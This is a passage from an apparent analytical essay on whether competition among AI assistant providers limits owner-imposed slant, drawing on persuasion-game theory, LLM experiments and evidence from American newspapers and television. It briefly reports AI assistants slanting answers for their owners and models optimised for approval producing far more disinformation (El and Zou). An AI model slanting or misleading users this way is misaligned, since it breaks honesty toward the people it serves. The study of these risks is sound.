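The owner who wants Alice to vote no gains 1.2 by making the assistant truthful, because the truth leads her to do so 40 percent of the time and silence never does. Alice compares the two assistants and chooses the truthful one. Silence is therefore not an equilibrium. Although the owner acts out of self-interest, Alice gets everything that a fully aligned provider would give her.

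The general proof follows the same reasoning:

1. Suppose Alice gets less than U* − 2ε in some equilibrium.
2. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a fully aligned provider would use. Alice would then choose that provider, because it offers her more than she has now.
3. She uses only one assistant, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.
4. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise.
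5. That average, apart from the constant, is within ε of Alice's payoff both before and after the switch. Her payoff rises by more than 2ε, so the average has to rise too.

The last two steps contradict each other, so at least one provider would gain by switching and the supposed equilibrium can't exist.

The owners' biases don't have to be equally strong. If one owner had a bonus of 6 for a yes and the other a bonus of 2 for a no, weighting the first by one-quarter and the second by three-quarters would cancel them. The number of providers on each side doesn't matter either. One dissenting provider is enough, even if ten others stay silent, as long as Alice can recognise what it offers.

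When both owners want Alice to vote yes, each gets her payoff plus 2 for a yes vote. Their aims are identical, so every weighted average of them is the same aim, and no constant c removes the bonus. The best choice of c leaves an ε of 1, which makes the guaranteed minimum 1 − 2 = −1, lower than Alice's worst possible payoff. If both assistants stay silent, each owner gets 2.6. An owner who broke the silence would get only 2.2, so neither does, and Alice is right only 60 percent of the time. Adding more owners with the same bias doesn't change this.

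Competition can still work in this case. If both assistants already tell the truth, neither owner can change Alice's vote by making its assistant silent, so honesty is also an equilibrium. But both owners prefer the silent equilibrium, and nothing in the model gives them a reason to leave it.

If the provider that Alice uses earns even a small fee, each provider tries to slant less than the other, as in the simplest model of Gentzkow and colleagues, until both assistants tell her everything. Opposing aims and competition for revenue therefore limit slant separately, and an owner who doesn't need the money is constrained only by rivals with different aims.

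Providers can also differ on one question and agree on another. Two owners might disagree about taxes but both prefer light regulation of AI companies. Competition could then protect Alice when she asks about the tax cut but not when she asks about the regulation. How often this happens depends on how far real assistants lean the same way.

### Opposing aims are not enough without rivalry

Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example that a user needs more than a variety of biased sources. The accused is guilty with probability two-thirds. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals. Their payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so the market alignment condition holds.

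If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge will convict anyway if she learns nothing more. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the accused is innocent and also in half of the guilty cases, which makes the judge just willing to acquit. After hearing both lawyers, the judge gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody. If the lawyers take account of each other, her average payoff is 2 in every equilibrium.

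Cross-checking two opposed newspapers worked because each printed every fact that favoured its side. In a persuasion model, senders can withhold even the facts that favour them. So for someone who consults two assistants with opposite slants, it matters whether each owner considers the other's slant when setting its own.

Consulting both providers can even be worse than comparing them and picking one. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a policymaker with two expert advisers. A policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Suppose each expert has a 10 percent chance of being unbiased and otherwise always wants the policy to go ahead. A policymaker with a single expert decides correctly 55 percent of the time, and one who hears both may be right only 59.5 percent of the time. A policymaker who compares what the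 two promise to reveal, and then listens to only one, decides correctly every time.

When the policymaker hears both experts, a biased expert loses nothing by always recommending the policy. If the other expert is also biased, the policy goes ahead, and if the other is honest, nothing the biased expert says could have saved it. When the policymaker will hear only one expert, each has to make a better offer than the other. An expert who isn't chosen can copy the chosen one's rule and improve it by promising to tell the truth if he turns out to be unbiased. This benefits both him and the policymaker, so competition rules out anything short of full honesty.

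The result holds if there is any chance, however small, that an expert is unbiased. If there is none, both experts are certain to share the same bias, and the policymaker can end up with no useful advice. Collina and colleagues' result does not require any chance that a provider is aligned with the user, but it does require the providers' biases to offset each other. Neither theory shows that competition protects users when all the providers are certain to share the same bias.

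Other work on competing senders is more cautious. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can increase or decrease how much senders reveal, depending on which signals each can use. They identified the condition under which competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. This guarantees little if the senders share a bias, since two owners who both want the user to say yes would reveal nothing if they colluded. In a related paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica let senders choose any signal, including one correlated with a rival's, and found that more competition tends to increase the information revealed.

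Two rivals may also be too few to produce full disclosure. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who disclose information about the quality of their own proposals and compete to be chosen. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but full disclosure occurs only in the limit as that number approaches infinity.

In a laboratory experiment, people behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

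### Testing the condition on language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models matches a person better than any single model does. For ethical judgements, they had GPT-4.1 mini play an everyday person with common sense and score 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They treated those scores as the user's aims. To simulate imperfect providers, they gave the same model 100 reworded versions of the instructions. For films, the user's aims were real people's average ratings on MovieLens, and the providers were 100 versions of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer would.

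They chose the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 versions available, the best non-negative combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version's for ethics and about 75 percent lower for films. It used about 18 versions for ethics and 26 for films. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. The results were similar when they replaced the rewordings with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

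They also used OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs people's answers to Pew Research surveys with those of nine language models. They picked 50 people at random from each survey panel and tried to reproduce each person's answers by combining the models' answers. The best non-negative combination consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests support the idea that a market can come closer to a user's aims than any one model in it. They don't show that it comes close enough, because the theorem depends on the largest error across all actions and states, and the tests measured the average error. They also provide little evidence about owners. The hard case is a set of owners who deliberately slant their models the same way, but a hundred rewordings of one prompt differ by accident. Even in OpinionQA, a model's survey answers may be a poor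 guide to what its owner would like users to do.

Collina and colleagues then calculated the equilibria of small games in which the user picks one assistant, which sends her a single message. Each game had up to five or six providers and only a few states and actions. They invented two sets of payoffs and took the third from MovieLens, with fans of different genres as the providers and the average viewer as the user. Her payoff never fell below the minimum that the theorem guarantees. In some games with ε above zero, it exactly equaled that minimum, so the guarantee is as strong as it can be in the worst case. In most games she did better than the minimum, and adding a second provider usually improved her payoff a lot.

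### Many users with different aims

A real provider serves millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares providers that can follow a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can, to providers that must offer everyone the same public model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are public in this sense.

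The weak market alignment condition requires each provider's payoff to split into separate pieces, one for each user's action. It also requires each user's aim to be close to a non-negative combination of the providers' pieces that concern her. Under this condition, when providers tailor their answers to each user, every user gets close in every equilibrium to what a fully aligned provider could give her using only the information that the relevant providers share. If she did much worse, some provider would gain by offering her a better rule, and could do so without changing anyone else's answers.

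When each provider offers one public model to all users, the same condition allows equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. Suppose the right answer is one of 200 numbers. Each of two users gets 1 for naming it, 0.01 for declining to guess and 0 for a wrong guess. One provider gets 1/3 if the first user answers correctly and 2/3 if the second user declines. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. If both providers say nothing, both users decline and each provider gets 2/3. If either provider published the answer, both users would learn it and that provider would get only 1/3. So neither publishes it, and each user gets 0.01 instead of 1.

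In a political version, two owners would each want their own side's voters to be informed but would care more about the other side's voters staying home.

Providers no longer stay silent when they can tailor their answers to each user. The first provider can raise its payoff by 1/3 by informing only the first user, and the second provider has the same incentive to inform the second user. In this prisoner's dilemma, both users end up informed, which benefits them, while each provider gets 1/3 instead of the 2/3 it had when both were silent.

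Tailoring had the opposite effect in the newspaper model, where every rival told a biased reader the same pleasing thing. The results differ because users here want to decide well, and for each of them some provider has a reason to help. Without competition, private answers would make it easier for a provider to exploit each user separately.

### The condition that repairs public models

Public models can also serve everyone if some providers meet a stronger condition. Each of these providers' own payoffs has to be close to a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs:

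Uⱼ ≈ λⱼ₁u₁ + … + λⱼₙuₙ + cⱼ

Here λⱼᵢ is the weight that provider j puts on user i, and every user needs a positive weight from at least one provider. If these providers can also reveal everything they know, each user gets close to her benchmark in every equilibrium. If they can't, a provider can start each conversation by asking the user which kind she is, then follow the best rule for that kind. This adds one round to the conversation but restores much of the benefit of tailoring, and users have no reason to lie.

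For owner-imposed slant, the repair excludes much of the problem by assumption. A provider meets the condition only if it wants every user to do well or, at worst, doesn't care about some of them, which rules out an owner who wants some people to act against their own interests. The guarantee for public models therefore needs some well-meaning providers, whereas tailored answers can work even if every owner is biased.

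Without tailoring, the arrival of a new user can also weaken existing users' guarantees. Collina and colleagues describe a provider that tells its only user the truth until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. The provider then informs neither user, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. In the tailored game, new users don't affect existing users' guarantees.

To measure both conditions, they used OpinionQA again, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The questions came from surveys in 2017 and 2021. Combinations of more models matched the groups' answers better, although some groups were harder to match. Among ideological groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest.

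The error for the stronger condition was 30 to 40 percent larger, and coverage was a bigger problem. A user's guarantee for public models falls short of her benchmark by up to 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives her. For the worst-covered ideological group, 1/λ was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models cut 1/λ by orders of magnitude. Even when 1/λ is 7, an ε of 0.05 could leave that group's guarantee 0.7 below its benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1.

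### What the proofs take for granted

Alice picks the truthful assistant because she knows both conversation rules in advance and can work out how well each would serve her. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this from experience with a product. That is plausible for computer code, because users can see whether it runs. But after a vote on a tax cut, Alice may never find out whether she chose correctly. If she can't tell which assistant served her better, the owner who wants a no vote would gain nothing by being honest.

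She also has to be free to choose. If the burden of switching to the truthful assistant exceeded the 0.4 she would gain, she would stay where she was. The truthful assistant also has to be as capable as the one it replaces. In the single-user model, all the assistants have the same information, so any of them could offer what a fully aligned provider would. If only the largest company's assistant had the information needed to advise her well, no competitor could match it by being more honest.

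Collina and colleagues assume that providers stick to the rules they announce, because companies release models with fixed weights and retraining is expensive. But an owner who can edit the system prompt could attract users with honest answers and slant the answers later. They accept that assistants that change over time may need a theory that doesn't assume commitment.

The model makes strong assumptions about how well everyone reasons. Alice has to know her own interests and draw exactly the right conclusions from what she hears. Providers have to find their best responses to each other, and Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier work showing that even a single sender's best response can be computationally intractable. The simulated games suggest that providers who improve their rules one step at a time can reach good outcomes, but those games were tiny.

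### Serving the user and telling the truth

The guarantees concern the user's aims, and accuracy may be only one of them. In the newspaper example, the reader who believed the value was 1 was happiest with a report of 0.6, although the data showed 0.2. By the standard of Collina and colleagues, an assistant that leads her to 0.6 is perfectly aligned with her. Competition could therefore satisfy the market alignment condition exactly and still leave her at 0.6.

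Companies can't observe users' aims directly and may rely on signs of approval instead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation in the elections, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more on social media. Those audiences rewarded messages that appealed to them, whereas Alice rewards an assistant only for leading her to a good decision.

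## What slant costs an owner: evidence from American newspapers

The providers in these models care only about influence. A real owner can also lose revenue by slanting, and the size of that loss determines how much slant the owner can afford.

Suppose an owner starts at the profit-maximising slant and moves towards a preferred one. The first small step costs almost nothing, because profit changes very little near its peak. Each further step costs more than the one before. The owner stops when the next step would cost more in lost profit than the extra influence is worth. If the lost profit and the owner's dissatisfaction both grow with the square of distance, the result is a weighted average:

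chosen slant = (k × profit-maximising slant + λ × owner's preferred slant) / (k + λ)

Here k measures how fast profit falls as slant moves away from the most profitable level, and λ measures how much the owner would pay to get closer to the preferred slant. If k is three times λ, the owner moves a quarter of the way from the most profitable slant to the preferred one. An owner with any political preference slants at least a little, so losing readers limits slant but doesn't eliminate it. Slant disappears only when k is enormous, as in the simplest model of competing outlets.

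### Measuring slant by phrases

In *What Drives Media Slant*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) estimated this loss for American daily newspapers. They first compared the news coverage of 433 papers in 2005 with speeches in Congress that year.

Opponents of the federal estate tax, a tax on the assets of people who have died, call it the "death tax". In 2005, Republicans in Congress used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often.

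The full method had three steps:

1. A program counted two- and three-word phrases in the speeches. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 1,000 that best distinguished the parties, after dropping those that were too rare or too common in newspapers.
2. For each phrase, they estimated how its share of a member's speech changed with George W. Bush's 2004 vote share in the member's district or state. This gave an intercept, a, and a slope, b.
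3. They counted the phrases in each newspaper and calculated the vote share that best fitted the mix.

With f as a phrase's share of all the counted phrases in a paper, and the sums running over the 1,000 phrases, the last step is

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

A paper with a slant of 0.47 uses these phrases like a member of Congress whose constituents gave Bush 47 percent of the two-party vote. The index compares papers with each other and can't show which is closest to the truth.

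The measure of slant is also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with their constituents' votes was 0.61, which implies that about 63 percent of its variation is noise. Its correlation with readers' ratings of newspapers was 0.40. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to leave out the Chicago Defender because its frequent use of "African American" put it more than 13 standard deviations from the average.

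### Finding the most profitable slant

To find out what readers wanted, Gentzkow and Shapiro used circulation figures by zip code for 290 of the papers. They estimated each zip code's politics from its residents' donations to the two parties. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a household's benefit from a paper falls with the square of its distance from the slant the household prefers:

benefit = everything else − γ × (paper's slant − preferred slant)²

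A zip code's preferred slant depends on the share of its political donations that goes to Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated γ and the preferred slants by comparing zip codes within the same local market. A right-leaning paper may sell well throughout a conservative region just because it is a good paper, but if it sells relatively better in the more Republican parts of the region, its politics are a more likely reason. They found that right-leaning papers did sell relatively better in more Republican zip codes, and left-leaning papers in more Democratic ones. The estimates imply a preferred slant of about 0.42 in a zip code where all donations went to Democrats and about 0.48 in one where they all went to Republicans.

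They could then calculate how many copies each paper would sell at any slant, and which slant would sell the most. Because they assumed that every copy earned the same margin, that slant was also the most profitable.

### How close the papers came

The table gives the main results. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate. Variable profit is what a newspaper earns before paying the costs that don't depend on circulation.

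| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slant of the average paper | 0.473 | 0.002 |
| Profit-maximising slant of the average paper | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| Variable profit lost by moving one standard deviation from the profit-maximising slant | 18% | 10 points |
| Share of within-state variation in slant explained by readers' politics | 22% | 4 points |
| Share of within-state variation in slant explained by owners | 4% | 5 points |

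The average newspaper was slightly to the right of its most profitable position, by about a third of a standard deviation. This counts against popular claims that journalists or politicians slant the American press as a whole far to one side. It is weaker evidence about owners, because owners with opposite politics could slant their newspapers in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

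The last two rows are more informative about owners. If 63 percent of the measured variation is noise, only 37 percent is real. Readers' politics, which explain 22 percent of the measured variation, would then account for about 60 percent of the real variation, and owners for about 10 percent. The estimate for owners is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error extends to about 13 percent of the measured variation, which would be roughly a third of the real variation. The data therefore rule out owners mattering as much as readers, but not a moderate role for owners.

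### The price of half a standard deviation

The 18 percent figure can be used to estimate roughly what slant costs an owner. As an illustration, if losses grow exactly with the square of the distance, going half as far costs a quarter as much. Gentzkow and Shapiro put the Washington Post's variable profit in 2004 at about $539 million, which can be used to convert these losses into dollars.

| Distance from the profit-maximising slant | Share of variable profit lost | Annual cost at the Post's size |
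|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of a standard deviation | 0.18% | $1 million |
| Half a standard deviation | 4.5% | $24 million |
| One standard deviation | 18% | $97 million |

An owner who chose half a standard deviation of slant would give up 4.5 percent of variable profit. The last tenth of a standard deviation would cost 1.6 percent, nine times as much as the first tenth, so the owner would choose it only if it were worth at least that much to them.

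These estimated losses are very uncertain. With a standard error of 10 points, the loss from moving a full standard deviation could be close to zero or nearly 40 percent, and the loss from moving half a standard deviation could be anywhere up to about 10 percent. Noise in the index also makes papers look further apart than they are. If 63 percent of the variance is noise, a standard deviation of real slant is only about 0.6 of a standard deviation of measured slant, and the loss from moving that far would be about 7 percent.

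Gentzkow and Shapiro used the 18 percent figure to judge whether journalists' own politics could explain the slant. They estimated that reporters' and editors' salaries came to about 10 percent of a typical paper's variable profit. If local journalists' preferred slant were one standard deviation from readers', equally good journalists willing to write for those readers would have to cost 180 percent more before the paper gave in to the local ones. Such a premium seems unlikely because journalists often move between regions. Stories from papers' Washington bureaus also followed the politics of readers at home, even though the reporters typically lived in Washington.

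### Looking for the owner's influence

If owners impose their politics, newspapers with the same owner should lean the same way. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared each newspaper's slant with the average slant of its owner's other newspapers. After they accounted for local votes and for the state, the correlation was 0.09, which could easily be chance. Without those adjustments it was 0.29, but owners tend to hold newspapers in the same region, where readers are alike and many stories are the same.

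Many groups were spread widely enough to test this. The New York Times Company, for example, owned papers in New York City, in Sarasota, Florida, and in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Among papers with the same owner, slant followed local readers' politics about as closely as it did in the whole sample. The test is weaker for a group whose papers are all in one state, because adjusting for the state could remove the owner's influence along with regional habits of speech. It also can't detect the influence of an owner with only one paper.

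Data on political donations partly fill that last gap. Among companies with several papers, slant had almost no correlation with executives' donations (−0.04) or with the company's own (0.01). For executives of independent papers, the correlation was 0.29. This was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real link.

The close match between newspapers and their readers could also mean that owners had succeeded in changing readers' politics, for example if a conservative owner's paper had made its town conservative. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used only the differences in local politics that they could predict from how many people attended church at least monthly between 1972 and 1998. Churchgoing strongly predicts how a place votes, and newspapers probably have little effect on church attendance.

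With this method, a paper's slant was 0.016 higher in a market that was 10 percentage points more Republican, compared with 0.015 in the ordinary estimate. The agreement is reassuring, although the standard error was four times as large as in the ordinary estimate. One weakness is that churchgoing might affect a paper's wording without changing its readers' politics. "Embryonic stem cell" is among the most Republican phrases on the list, and religious towns may want more news about stem cells whichever party they vote for.

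Mankiw (2014), in *Media Slant*, concluded that media owners generally give customers what they want and don't try to mould the public to their own politics. That goes further than the evidence. Owners may have stayed close to the profitable slant because moving away was expensive (a high k) or because they had little wish to move (a low λ), and both have the same effect in the formula for the owner's choice. The behaviour of a chain run for its shareholders is also weak evidence of what someone who buys a paper for influence would do. The analysis left out the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, USA Today and the Christian Science Monitor because they had no well-defined local market. Three newspaper acquisitions between 2000 and 2005 brought no clear change in slant, but three are too few to settle the matter, and Ornaghi (2026) found large effects on local coverage when the biggest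 television conglomerates took over stations.

### Discipline without rivals

Nearly all of these newspapers were local monopolies. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a paper whose slant departs from its readers' politics loses readers to television, the internet or no news source, but not to another newspaper. Their results are therefore evidence that readers can put pressure on an owner by leaving, but they don't show how much a direct rival would add to that pressure. The pressure kept papers close to their readers' politics, whether or not that made the coverage more accurate.

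For assistants, the loss could be larger than 18 percent, because someone who dislikes an assistant's politics can switch to another that does the same work, which was rarely possible with a local paper. It could also be smaller, because politics is only one of many things people use an assistant for.

### Topics on which the owner has money at stake

The phrase index averages a year of coverage across many subjects, so it can miss strong slant on a few of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledged this and gave coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act as an example.

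The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from this change with those whose parent companies did not. The two groups reported on the change in substantially different ways, and the papers whose owners would benefit covered it more favourably.

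The Act also gave existing television broadcasters free use of airwaves worth $11 billion to $70 billion. Snider and Page concluded in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands* that owners' economic interests affected coverage of this giveaway. They warned against generalising from a case in which owners had so much to gain.

The owner's calculation explains why these findings are compatible with a negligible owner effect on overall slant. Suppose a topic makes up 1 percent of a paper's coverage and the owner shifts it by one standard deviation. If readers react to each topic separately, the paper loses about 1 percent of the 18 percent, or 0.18 percent of its variable profit. If they react only to the paper's average slant, the shift is a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the loss under the square rule is 0.0018 percent. For a paper of the Post's size, these losses range from about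 $10,000 to $1 million a year. A change in the law could easily be worth more than that to the parent company.

The threat of losing readers therefore restrains an owner least on narrow subjects that matter a lot to the owner and little to readers. One example is an AI company's own controversies, which Finke and Casper tested.

The results may not hold in countries with less press freedom or more state ownership. Gentzkow and Shapiro cited Silvio Berlusconi's influence over Italian media as a counterexample. Baum and Zhukov (2018), in *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, found that common ownership makes newspapers' coverage more alike, but that this effect is weaker in markets where varied hard news is more common. Where the press was free, market pressure had more influence and common ownership had less.

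### What rivals added in 1924

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied competition itself in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, using data from 1924, when hundreds of American towns had more than one daily newspaper. Most papers were or had been affiliated with the Republican or Democratic party, so their politics are easy to classify. Of the 338 towns in the sample with at least two dailies, 54 percent had both Republican and Democratic papers.

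New papers tended to avoid the party of the paper already in town. Among towns with similar voting records, a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican if the existing paper was Republican rather than Democratic.

Local politics pushed a town's newspapers towards the same party, but competition between them pushed them towards different parties almost as strongly. A Republican first paper is a sign of a Republican area, which should make a second Republican paper more likely. Yet a town's second paper was Republican 51 percent of the time if the first was Republican, and 48 percent of the time if the first was Democratic. To separate the effects of politics and competition, Gentzkow and colleagues paired each town with another of similar size, 100 to 400 kilometres away in the same state. The towns in a pair were close enough to have similar politics but too far apart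 for their papers to compete. The second paper in one town was Republican 64 percent of the time if the first paper in the other was Republican, and 31 percent of the time if it was Democratic.

They then built a model of readers, advertisers and newspapers, and used it to simulate what would have happened under other conditions.

| Simulated condition | Towns with papers from both parties | Households reading papers from both parties |
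|---|---|---|
| Papers compete as they did in 1924 | 143 | 2.9% |
| Each paper chooses its party as if it had no rivals | 68 | 1.4% |
| One owner controls every paper in a town | 62 | 1.1% |

If rivals had not affected papers' choice of party, about half of the towns with both views would have had only one. The exact numbers depend on the model, which predicts 143 towns with both views when there were actually 183. But the drop is large, and it supports Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction that rivals move apart politically.

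In the simulation, putting all of a town's papers under one owner reduced variety mainly because that owner opened fewer papers. Among towns that still had several papers, the share with papers from both parties stayed roughly the same. But the simulation assumed that owners wanted only profit, so it can't show what a partisan who bought every paper in town would do.

Advertising gave papers another reason to differ. Gentzkow and colleagues estimated that a reader who took only one paper was worth $13.47 a year in advertising, while a reader whom advertisers could also reach through another paper was worth $7.44. Papers from the same party shared more readers, so a paper could protect its advertising revenue by choosing a different party from its rival. Free assistants might not converge on the same slant either if advertisers pay for them and many people use several, because each provider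 could gain from attracting users whom its rivals don't reach.

The 1924 evidence shows that competition can widen the range of views available, but not that it makes each paper less slanted, because party labels don't measure how far a paper tilted its coverage. Most readers also didn't take advantage of the wider range. In the simulation of actual conditions, 22 percent of households lived in a town with papers from both parties, and only about one in eight of those read both.

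## What happened when new owners changed the slant of television and newspapers

When an outlet is sold, its audience stays the same at first, so researchers can see how the new owner changes the coverage and how many people stop reading or watching. The best evidence comes from American local television, because several stations usually compete in each market and viewers can switch channels for free.

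### Sinclair's purchase of ten newsrooms

The Sinclair Broadcast Group owns television stations across the United States and has a reputation for conservative politics. It requires all of them to air certain segments it produces centrally, and in 2017 many of these featured Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. That September, Sinclair bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten Media Group, including ten that produced their own news.

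In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) used this purchase to measure how an owner affects the news. They collected transcripts of weekday newscasts from 743 stations between June and December 2017 and divided them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each. They then compared changes in coverage at the ten stations with changes at rival stations in the same markets. The rivals had the same events to report and similar viewers, so their coverage indicates what the ten would have done under their old owner.

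A program sorted the segments by topic. For those mainly about national politics, Martin and McCrain measured slant by comparing each station's phrases with those of members of Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done for newspapers.

| Measure | Change at the ten stations relative to their rivals |
|---|---|
| Share of news time on national politics | Up 3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average level |
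| Share of news time on local politics | Down about 1.4 percentage points |
| Slant | 0.023 further right, or about one standard deviation |
| Households watching a newscast | Down about 600, or 2.5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero |

In a half-hour newscast, three percentage points is 54 seconds. The change in slant was more striking, with the ten stations moving from slightly left of their rivals before the sale to the right of them afterwards. Their new slant almost exactly matched that of the stations Sinclair already owned, which suggests that the company brought them into line with the rest of its network.

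A shift of one standard deviation is large for local news, where stations sound much alike, but small on the scale used for Congress, which runs from −1 to 1. The shift is also relative to the rivals, whose language moved left by 0.021 that autumn while the language of the ten stations barely changed. Attributing that gap to Sinclair assumes that the ten would also have moved left without the sale. The two groups had moved in parallel before the sale, which supports the assumption. Still, with so few stations, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

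The audience figures are also imprecise. They cover less than four months after the sale, and they are compatible with a small gain or with a loss of about 2,200 households (9 percent of a typical newscast's audience). Martin and McCrain thought the losses might grow as viewers noticed the change. At stations that Sinclair had owned for longer, news ratings were about one percentage point lower than those of rivals in the same market. Ratings are percentages of all households with a television, most of which are not watching any given newscast, so one point amounts to nearly 30 percent of a typical audience.

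Politics may not fully explain Sinclair's changes to coverage. The stations it bought gave more time to scandals involving Trump, which a partisan owner might have played down, and that increase was about as large as the increase for foreign policy. They did not add crime stories, which might have helped conservative causes but require local reporters. Martin and McCrain concluded that Sinclair was at least partly saving money, since it can run one national story in every market it serves.

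Gentzkow and Shapiro took the profit-maximising slant to be the one that sold the most newspapers, but Sinclair could profit from coverage that viewers liked less if it was cheaper to make. An AI provider that serves many countries with one model has a similar reason to accept answers that suit some of its users badly.

### Three large owners compared

Sinclair is only one owner, and may be unusual. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) studied purchases by the three largest owners of American television stations, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray. They had transcripts from 723 stations for 2013 to 2019 and audience data from 2011. They counted mentions of local places and politicians to measure how local the news was, but did not measure partisan slant.

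| New owner | Mentions of local places | Advertising time in local news | News audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | Down about 10% | Up 6.3% | No detectable change |
| Nexstar | Up by a similar amount | Up 3.9% | Possibly up slightly |
| Gray | No significant change | No clear change | No detectable change |

Sinclair's cut grew to about 18 percent by the third year. Coverage of local politicians changed even more, by 30 to 40 percent of its usual level, with Sinclair again reducing it and Nexstar increasing it. The companies are similar in size and structure, and the differences remained when Martin and colleagues compared only stations in the same market. They suspected that the owners' aims partly explained the contrast. Sinclair's executives gave mostly to Republicans, whereas Nexstar's political action committee split its donations evenly between the parties.

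Sinclair's viewers got less local news and almost one extra commercial per half hour, but they kept watching. The estimates rule out an audience loss of more than 2.2 to 2.7 percent.

That makes it hard to attribute the 30 percent gap at Sinclair's older stations to its editorial choices. Martin and colleagues found that Sinclair tended to buy stations whose news ratings were already low, so much of the gap probably existed before the purchase. They did not measure slant, but the viewers in their data were reacting to everything Sinclair did to a station, including any change in its politics.

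### Why so few viewers left

Martin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people watch local news for many reasons, and politics is a small part of what they get. A viewer who wants the weather forecast and the football scores will sit through a national story in between. Second, the sale is almost invisible to viewers, because the station usually keeps its presenters, schedule and visual style, and the programmes before and after the news don't change.

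Martin and colleagues also found no sign of a large response from other stations in the same markets. In theory, a competitor should gain by offering what the altered station has stopped offering, but it has little to gain if viewers aren't looking for an alternative.

There must be a limit to what people will tolerate. Martin and colleagues point to Venezuela, where viewers responded when Hugo Chávez interrupted television programmes with long political speeches. But the American owners changed their coverage of local politicians by a third or more without getting near that limit. When an audience barely reacts, the owner's preferences have more influence on what it sees.

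The strength of the audience's reaction can have a large effect on the owner's choice. In the formula for newspaper owners, an owner who weighs lost profit three times as heavily as politics moves a quarter of the way towards the slant they prefer. If the audience reacts only a third as strongly, the same owner moves halfway.

### What rival stations still prevented

Martin and colleagues also looked for effects on political knowledge, using surveys that asked Americans whether they had heard of their member of the House of Representatives, whether they approved of that person and how they planned to vote. Despite the large changes in coverage, they found no clear effect on these answers after any of the three companies entered a market.

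A second test shows that local television does inform voters. Some congressional districts fit inside one television market, while others are split between several. Stations give more airtime to a representative who serves a large share of their viewers, and people in those stations' markets know more about the representative, even compared with others in the same district. A sale changes too little of the coverage to have much effect on voters, because it usually affects only one of a market's three or four news stations.

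Suppose 100,000 people in a city watch local news, divided equally among four stations, and a new owner slants one of them. If nobody switches, the owner reaches 25,000 people. If a tenth of the station's viewers leave for its rivals, the owner reaches 22,500. The rivals limit the owner's influence mainly because they already had the other 75,000 viewers, and this limit holds even if nobody notices the slant.

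This doesn't discipline the owner, who has no reason to slant less. The 25,000 viewers get the same coverage whether the city has four stations or one. Consistent with this, Martin and colleagues found signs that Sinclair's arrival did reduce political knowledge where its stations had above-average ratings.

The protection also depends on how the audience is divided. American regulators generally forbid a company from controlling more than one of the four most-watched stations in a market. Martin and colleagues warned that newspapers provide much less protection, since most places have only one or two. Users may be divided less evenly among assistants than viewers are among television stations, and an owner who slanted the most popular assistant could reach most of the market at once.

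Outlets can have the same market shares whether people use several of them or only one. Martin and McCrain borrow an example from the economist Andrea Prat, in which three outlets each have a third of the total audience. If everyone divides their time equally among all three, they can check each outlet's claims against the other two. If each person uses only one, each owner has a monopoly over a third of the public.

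### Italy, where viewers did switch

Silvio Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national television channels for ten years between 1994 and 2011. He owned three and gained control of the other three as prime minister. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) studied what happened when his coalition replaced the centre-left government in 2001.

News on Italian public television moved to the right. Viewers on the right watched more of it, while viewers on the left switched from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled. Durante and Knight found that this switching offset a significant part, but not all, of the rightward shift in the news Italians saw.

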